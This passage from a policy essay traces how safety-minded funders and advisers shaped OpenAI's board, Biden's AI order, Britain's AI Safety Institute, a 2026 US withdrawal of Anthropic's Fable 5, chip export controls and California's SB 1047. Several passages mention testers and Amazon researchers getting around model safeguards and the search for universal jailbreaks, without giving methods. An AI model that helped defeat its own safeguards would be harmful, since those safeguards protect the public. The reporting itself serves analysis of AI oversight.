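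The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and dismiss the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. These powers are considerable on paper, but almost the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, including Altman. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), when Musk's lawyer asked Altman in 2026 whether he would ever fire himself as head of the company, he answered, "I have no current plan".

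The Foundation also owns a share of the company that OpenAI's lawyer valued at $200 billion in May 2026. Schizer, whom Musk was paying $1,500 an hour, argued that the nonprofit had given up a lot of value in the restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. The jury rejected Musk's claims that month because he had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission. A board that tried to slow the company now would risk its own charity's wealth and face employees whose shares are worth more than in 2023.

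### The effect on pace

The board's dismissal of Altman lasted only five days. It would not have happened without Toner and McCauley, who supplied two of the four votes needed, or without Sutskever. The effective altruism movement's influence was therefore necessary but far from sufficient.

The dismissal hardly changed the speed of development. OpenAI lost about a week of its managers' attention, and the company said business customers had not dropped their plans, according to CIO Dive. If the directors had prevailed, the effect might have been larger, because moving to Microsoft could have set the researchers back by several months. But Anthropic and Google had models about as good as GPT-4 by March 2024, so progress across the industry would probably have been delayed by less than that.

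The affair may have slightly sped up AI development in the long run, because it removed the directors most likely to object to a risky release. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded two teams that worked on long-term safety, though it is unclear whether the old board would have prevented this. Sutskever and Murati both left that year and founded their own AI companies, which took talent from OpenAI but added competitors. The defeat also hurt the reputation of safety advocates as directors. Scott Bickley, a technology analyst, welcomed the 2024 appointments, telling CIO Dive that "adults are now running the company".

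## Funded advisers and staff in the US and British governments

In the three weeks before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, President Biden ordered AI companies to report their largest training runs, and the British government announced an institute to test their models. People whom effective altruists had funded or worked with reportedly contributed to both decisions.

### From a grant to a desk in the Senate

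Few people who work for Congress know much about AI, so donors can supply missing expertise by paying for experts. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, selects and trains fellows with technical knowledge, whom an office or agency then takes on and supervises. Horizon pays their salaries, which a 1970 law allows. Fellows brief members and help draft bills. An office can extend a fellow's placement or offer a permanent job.

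In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon the year before. More than a dozen of Horizon's AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

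Open Philanthropy also paid for research at think tanks, which supply Congress with reports and expert witnesses. It provided almost all the money for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Helen Toner worked while she sat on OpenAI's board. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, left for the Biden White House and then became head of RAND, a much older and larger think tank. Jeff Alstott, who worked with him at the White House, also moved to RAND. In September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's directors.

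| Recipient | Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55M | Setting up the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42M | Continuing its work |
| Horizon | 2022 | $2.9M | First group of fellows |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5M | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10M | Biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5M | Policy training, a graduate school, China studies, research |
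| RAND | Later gift | $2.5M | Policy training and research |

The figure for Horizon comes from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The figures for the last two gifts come from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and Open Philanthropy. The grants total about $128 million, a little over a third of what the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, committed to AI safety in August 2026. Matheny could spend the gifts to RAND at his discretion.

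Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that the fellowships were a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organisation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows.

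A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 complicates these replies. In it, the funder invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that they need not hold any particular worldview. Even so, people who think extinction from AI is science fiction would be less likely to apply.

The senators' offices said elected members made the decisions. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had mostly worked on a law about computer chips. The number of placements therefore overstates how many fellows were writing AI rules.

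Their access let them promote AI licensing in Congress, but Congress did not pass a licensing law. In April 2023 Alstott wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee, and Alstott testified in the Senate about existential risk. Senator Mitt Romney said that such testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected that only the richest companies could cope with licensing. Levine answered that rules aimed at frontier models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing, which makes it less likely that the network was simply serving the company.

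### What studies of the network can establish

Sociologists call a group that shares values and agrees about what counts as evidence an epistemic community. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) applied the term to AI safety after observing the field's online forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that close personal ties and a shared vocabulary gave the community influence but also created a risk of uniform thinking, and they noted that a relatively small group had outsized sway over policy.

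This helps explain why a modest sum could have considerable influence. If a senator's adviser, a think tank's witness and a White House official have all read the same forums, the senator may hear one argument three times and mistake it for independent agreement. But a study of how a community forms its beliefs cannot measure how many decisions would have gone differently without that community.

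AI researchers influenced governments before most of this money arrived. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) counted more than 30 national and international AI strategies that AI researchers had contributed to. Many of those researchers had no connection to effective altruism, and contributing to a strategy is much less influential than deciding what it contains.

Companies use similar methods for the opposite purpose. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes former policymakers who take jobs with AI companies, large political donations, and the repeated argument that regulation stifles innovation. Safety advocates therefore competed for officials' attention with businesses that had far more money.

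### Biden's order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It dealt with discrimination, privacy, jobs and much else, but its reporting rule was closest to the safety advocates' aims. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government. It also had to report how it protected the model from theft and what its safety tests had found.

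If each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a data centre with 25,000 chips completes 10^19 a second and would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the threshold. No company was known to have trained a model with that many operations when Biden signed the order.

The rule could not slow such a company down, because it did not require permission to continue training. The company could file its report and carry on the same day, whatever its tests had found. Reporting could have affected the pace of development only later, if officials had used what they learned to set limits.

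Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to draft the rule. According to a summary by Best of AI, Politico based its report on an AI researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that the organisation exists to research important topics and share the results (quoted in DailyAI, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order*, 2023). The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee later wrote to RAND to ask what part it had played.

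The recording is good evidence that RAND took part, but it doesn't show that the funding led to the rule. VentureBeat noted that Matheny and Alstott had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before they joined RAND, so officials already knew them and might have consulted them without the funding. RAND also wasn't the only source of the idea. The Future of Life Institute had suggested a threshold based on computation for its proposed six-month pause that spring.

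Donald Trump campaigned on repealing the order and rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The order had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but never completed it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology created a US AI Safety Institute under Biden's order and hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had once advised Open Philanthropy. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* treated his appointment as a sign of the movement's reach. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It still evaluates frontier models under agreements with their developers, but it cannot restrict them, and it lacks adequate funding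 and a confirmed director, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

### Britain's taskforce and institute

The British government did more than the American one to build its own team of testers. In April 2023 it promised £100 million for an AI taskforce. In June it appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published a Financial Times essay with a headline about slowing the race to "God-like AI".

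Politico's October article stated that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it gave the claim one sentence and named none of them. The taskforce's advisory board included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, but also the head of Britain's signals intelligence agency. "Largely dominated" is probably too strong, though the taskforce clearly shared the movement's concern with catastrophic risk.

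On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an AI summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but nobody promised to build them more slowly. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which the next government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

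Companies voluntarily give the institute early access to their models. Its testers try to get past a model's safeguards or make it help with a crime, then tell the company what they found. Their findings can prompt the company to fix the model and might persuade it to delay the release. Hogarth had publicly called for a slowdown, but the institute he built with a budget, a staff and the prime minister's support cannot order a company to hold a model back.

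The institute helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. In June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government forced the model offline. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it and that their own government could not turn it back on.

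### The American order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Trump's officials had treated Biden's modest rules as a burden on industry, but some now wanted checks of their own. Just Security reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug".

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's briefing. On 2 June Trump privately signed a weaker version, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. The procedure has three steps:

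1. Officials design a secret test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

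Taking part is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any requirement for a licence or for approval before release. It deals almost entirely with cyberattacks, whereas Biden's order covered a much wider range of AI's dangers.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a general-use version of a stronger model, Mythos 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

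On Thursday 11 June, Amazon gave officials a report on how its researchers had got around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. White House officials asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the NSA replied that Fable's safeguards could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Axios found that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

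Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says that the company was given 90 minutes to do so in a 1 p.m. call, without any details of the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, with civil and criminal penalties for violations, Fortune (2026) reported. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone that night.

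The directive's legal basis was probably a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that a particular export needs a licence. Officials had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular customers in China, but never to cut off all foreigners from a product.

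On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored access worldwide by the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to the Atlantic Council, the company agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations.

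### Who wanted the withdrawal

Security and trade officials made the decision, and the known callers were companies. No account of those two days mentions a safety campaigner, a Horizon fellow or a think tank that effective altruists fund. The target had closer ties to the movement than any other leading AI company.

Their motives are less certain. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a flaw, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the flaw. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained the basis for this, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspicion.

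Others suspected revenge, because earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection. Amazon's role is also hard to interpret, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to harm it. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, so Amazon may have given its warning in response to that request.

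Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI as the place for such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported. He did not confirm that CAISI had contributed, and events moved fast enough to leave some doubt that it had. If it did, an office that grew out of Biden's order helped to justify the withdrawal.

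Anthropic also disputed the technical case, arguing that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same weaknesses. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, thought the response was far out of proportion. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed a letter making a similar argument. The NSA's finding counts against these arguments, but the government published none of its evidence.

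### A licence in practice

The letter changed other companies' behavior. OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that officials had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June order is now voluntary in name only. Kessler came close to agreeing when he said companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's procedure.

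People who disagree about regulation have made similar criticisms of the system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the criticism that the system is the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and applied after the fact. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

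The administration reportedly finished its detailed framework in early August and kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would hurt the British institute, whose tests depend on getting American models early.

Even strict licensing of releases may do little to slow development. A company can train its next model while officials examine the last one, so a 30-day review delays each release by a month without lengthening the gap between models. The company can also use an unreleased model for its own research, where METR found most of the recent acceleration. To slow development, a government would have to restrict training or internal use.

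The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models, which probably slowed some of their work. The effect on the whole frontier must have been very small, however. If every leading company had stopped all progress for 19 days and never caught up, the best models' time horizon would afterwards have been about 11% shorter than otherwise, at the late-2026 rate. In fact, only some of one company's staff lost access to two models, while its rivals carried on. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released a new model in mid-June and that another, Moonshot, released one in July that beat Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard.

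The shutdown may even speed up development elsewhere. French politicians called it a reason for Europe to control its own AI, and Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, complained that Britain had put safety ahead of building competitive systems. If their governments now fund new frontier laboratories, more developers will be competing to build advanced AI.

### The four questions

Safety advocates got some of the decisions they wanted. Biden's order contained a reporting rule that RAND staff had reportedly helped write, and Britain created a testing institute whose priorities matched the advocates' own. Congress did not pass the licensing law they wanted. By 2026 the United States had something close to licensing, but the people who brought it about were mostly worried about hackers and China.

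Given the alarm over ChatGPT, Biden would almost certainly have issued an order on AI without the funded advisers and staff, but the reporting rule might well have been missing or taken another form. Sunak would probably still have wanted a summit, but without people who took catastrophic risk seriously, it might have been about jobs and investment, and Britain might have no comparable team of testers. The 2026 withdrawal could easily have happened without any funded adviser. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos may have done more to prepare officials to act, though a model that good at hacking would have alarmed them before long.

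Neither the reporting rule nor the British institute had a visible effect on the speed of development. The withdrawal kept Fable 5 from the public for 19 days and may have slowed some of Anthropic's research. It also disproved the strongest version of the futility argument, because within about a day of hearing a complaint, a government stopped a leading company from offering its best model. Whether the withdrawal speeds up or slows development in the long run depends on whether American officials extend that power from releases to training, and on how many other countries respond by building their own models.

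## US export controls on AI chips to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Researchers funded by effective altruists had already argued for controls of this kind. Such controls can stop companies abroad from training frontier models, which require enormous computing power, whereas neither Biden's reporting rule nor Britain's testing institute could stop a company from training a model.

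### The computing bottleneck

A training run large enough to trigger Biden's reporting rule takes about 116 days on 25,000 chips. With a tenth as many chips, it would take more than three years, and the model would be long out of date by the end. Developers also need chips to serve customers and to run experiments, which take up most of their computing budgets, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

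Few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia designs most of them in California, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with machines from ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the most advanced models. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. A government with influence over these companies can limit a whole country's computing power, but it can do little to stop ideas from spreading through published papers and staff who change jobs.

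China's own chips are a poor substitute so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's output that year will match 23 million H100s. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's best machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

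### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's A100 completes 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The speed of data exchange matters because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips that constantly share results. The department also restricted the equipment that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips.

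Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the restricted chips but had slower links to other chips. Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s within a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. In October 2023 the department stopped testing link speed. It restricted every chip with a performance score of at least 4,800, and chips with a score of at least 1,600 if they also scored at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. The density test stops a seller from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was too slow to be much use for training but had plenty of memory bandwidth for running trained models.

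| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Free to sell |

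In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. That left Chinese companies free to rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Singapore, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains.

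Trump's officials also changed course on direct sales. They restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of it. On 8 December they announced that they would allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip. McGuire opposed that decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

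On 16 November 2026 the department restricted the renting of AI chips to Chinese-owned companies. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence before it gives them access to restricted chips with a combined score above 12 million, or about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reported. Online shops and social networks can still rent chips to recommend products and posts.

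Congress is close to going further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on 4 December that its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also limit remote access.
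- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then impose controls on foreign suppliers such as ASML.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some means of tracking their location or checking that they are still in the buyer's inventory.

### Who wanted the controls

Security officials had begun to restrict Chinese technology companies before effective altruists had much influence on the policy. Trump's first administration blacklisted Huawei in May 2019 and pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Its officials worried about spying, weapons and dependence on Chinese equipment.

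CSET, a Georgetown think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, opened that same year and supplied technical detail. In 2020 two of its researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, argued that democracies should withhold chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. Flynn had come from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where much of the movement's thinking about AI began.

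Several people from CSET then joined the Biden administration. Jason Matheny, its founding director, coordinated policy on technology and national security at the White House until the summer of 2022. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, ran the National Security Council's technology office when the October rule came out, and Khan worked there too. But Chhabra's field was competition with China, and working at a think tank funded by effective altruists did not make him one.

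These careers are stronger evidence of access than of influence. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The Commerce Department justified the rule by citing Chinese weapons and surveillance, which would have been reason enough for most officials even if nobody had feared losing control of AI. The government also went further than Khan and Flynn had proposed, since they wanted China to keep buying finished chips. CSET's main effect was probably on the rule's design, because it showed officials which few products a rule had to cover.

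Events since 2025 also suggest that research was not decisive. In 2025 Nvidia led the lobbying that kept an earlier bill by Senator Jim Banks out of the defence package. The case for controls was much the same a year later, but by then The New York Times had reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was close to a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Sponsors of all three bills quickly called for Congress to pass them, and Banks and Elizabeth Warren cited the scandal, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Having bills ready helped advocates of controls, but the scandal probably swayed more votes than any think tank did.

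### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. It combines one estimate based on indictments and reports of missing chips with another based on the number and size of sellers on China's grey market. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the top of that range would mean that most of China's AI computing power was smuggled. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected.

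The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smuggled chips supply about 22% of China's AI computing power in 2026 and chips rented abroad another 24%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. If so, nearly half comes through routes the controls had failed to close. Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, though the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026. In December 2025, one of them went to inspect servers in a South-East Asian warehouse and, according to an indictment, saw dummy servers fitted with stickers peeled from the real ones.

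Even so, China is short of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China, including chips it makes itself, compared with 72% to the United States. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a problem for his company and that money never had been. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek later lost time on a new model because it tried to use Huawei's chips. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. Chinese executives have reasons to complain about the controls and to play down expectations, so their statements are weaker evidence of a shortage than DeepSeek's delay.

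### The gap between American and Chinese models

On Epoch AI's general capability index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Many other measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. They give a rough idea of how far China is behind, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026.

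The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. These comparisons leave out models that American companies keep to themselves or share only with approved partners, so the true gap is probably wider.

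Models seven months behind the leader's used to have half the leader's time horizon, but because progress has sped up, they now have about a quarter.

### What else could explain the gap

Distillation is one reason Chinese developers are not further behind, despite a tenfold shortage of computing power. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. It gets some of the benefit of the other developer's spending without repeating it. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a smaller one this way, the smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics test on which R1 scored 79.8%.

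Distillation does not need much data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, can be enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer use several times less computing power, though not ten times less. Companies also copy methods from rivals' papers and hire rivals' staff.

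The measured gap therefore depends partly on how quickly followers can copy a new release. Even a Chinese company with unlimited chips might need three months to work out what had changed and train its own model. If American companies kept their best models private, the gap would grow even if the export rules stayed the same.

Other factors would hold Chinese developers back even without export controls. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they could not afford to match American companies' chip purchases. Beijing has itself restricted imports of the H20. Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots than about reaching general AI first, though he attributed these priorities partly to the scarcity of chips. Plentiful chips also do not guarantee a good model.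 Raschka found that Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's, although the company can buy as many chips as it likes.

### Whether the controls slow the race or sharpen it

Critics say the controls give China a reason to build an industry the United States cannot influence. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that this happened with satellites. In 1998 he voted to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by developing models without American parts. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

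Huawei's output has grown, but from a very low base, and it is still less than 4% of Nvidia's. China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before the 2022 controls and would have continued without them. The satellite comparison works better as a warning about the 2030s, when Chinese factories may have the machines and memory they now lack.

Controls can also make governments more hostile. China retaliated by cutting off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume some chip sales to get them back. Politicians who justify controls as a way to win a race can use the same argument against safety rules at home. If the Chinese government believes the United States wants to hold China back permanently, it has less reason to trust an American proposal for a joint slowdown.

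Supporters reply that a lead gives the United States time. Dario Amodei backs the three bills and argues that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz, who agrees. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, says stricter controls would also strengthen the American position in negotiations over an AI treaty. China might accept limits in exchange for chips, and the tracking technology in the Chip Security Act could help inspectors check that both sides complied.

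American companies could all pause AI development for three to seven months before losing their lead, depending on which measure of the gap with China is right. They could pause for somewhat longer if Chinese developers rely on copying them.

So far nobody has used the lead to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google race against one another as well as against China, and a wider lead over Moonshot does not make any of them less afraid of the other two. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead also rules out giving up any of it for the sake of caution. The lead is useful for slowing down only if the American government makes its companies slow down together, which export controls do not do.

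### Did the controls change the pace?

Safety advocates who favoured controls got much of what they wanted in 2022 and 2023. They had setbacks in 2025, when Trump's officials dropped the diffusion rule and approved H200 sales to China. But by December 2026 they were close to getting stricter limits than before.

The United States would probably have restricted advanced chips by 2024 even without CSET, because both parties were alarmed about China. It might have acted a year or so later than it did and used a list of banned companies instead of a limit on computing power. Such a list would have been easier to evade.

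The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. They may account for one to four months of the average seven-month gap. This is a guess, because Chinese developers have less money and would have lagged anyway, and distillation makes the slowdown look smaller than it is. The effect should grow if the government enforces the rule on renting and Congress passes the three bills.

The most advanced AI is developed in the United States, where the controls may have sped up development very slightly. Chips that cannot go to China are available to American companies, and data centre operators in Malaysia who lose Chinese tenants are already looking for American ones. But the 880,000 chips approved for China equal less than 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026, even if each is as powerful as an H100, so diverting them to American companies could not speed up development much. The controls would slow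 the most advanced AI only if the US government used its lead over China to restrain American companies, or traded the chips for a Chinese promise to slow down too.

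## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so export controls do not restrain them. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a bill that would have let a court stop any of them from releasing a dangerous model, but the governor vetoed it. California and New York then adopted milder laws, which mainly require companies to publish safety plans and follow them. The European Union can go further and order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market.

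### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help to write it and lobby for it. The three sponsors of SB 1047 were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns for guaranteed incomes. Safety advocates usually comment on other people's drafts, but they helped to write this one.

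The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had duties at each stage:

1. Before training, it had to protect the model from theft, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and write a detailed safety protocol.
2. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, it had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm" and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not use or release the model.
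3. Afterwards, it had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harm meant mass casualties from weapons such as engineered viruses. It also included cyberattacks on infrastructure, and crimes that an AI committed with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

The second duty applied to a company's own use of a model as well as to its release. Unlike licensing of releases, the ban could therefore have covered a developer's use of a new model to design its successor, because that use was not part of the new model's own training or evaluation.

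If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a training run that cost $1 billion, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to stop, even before any harm occurred.

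### The coalitions and the amendments

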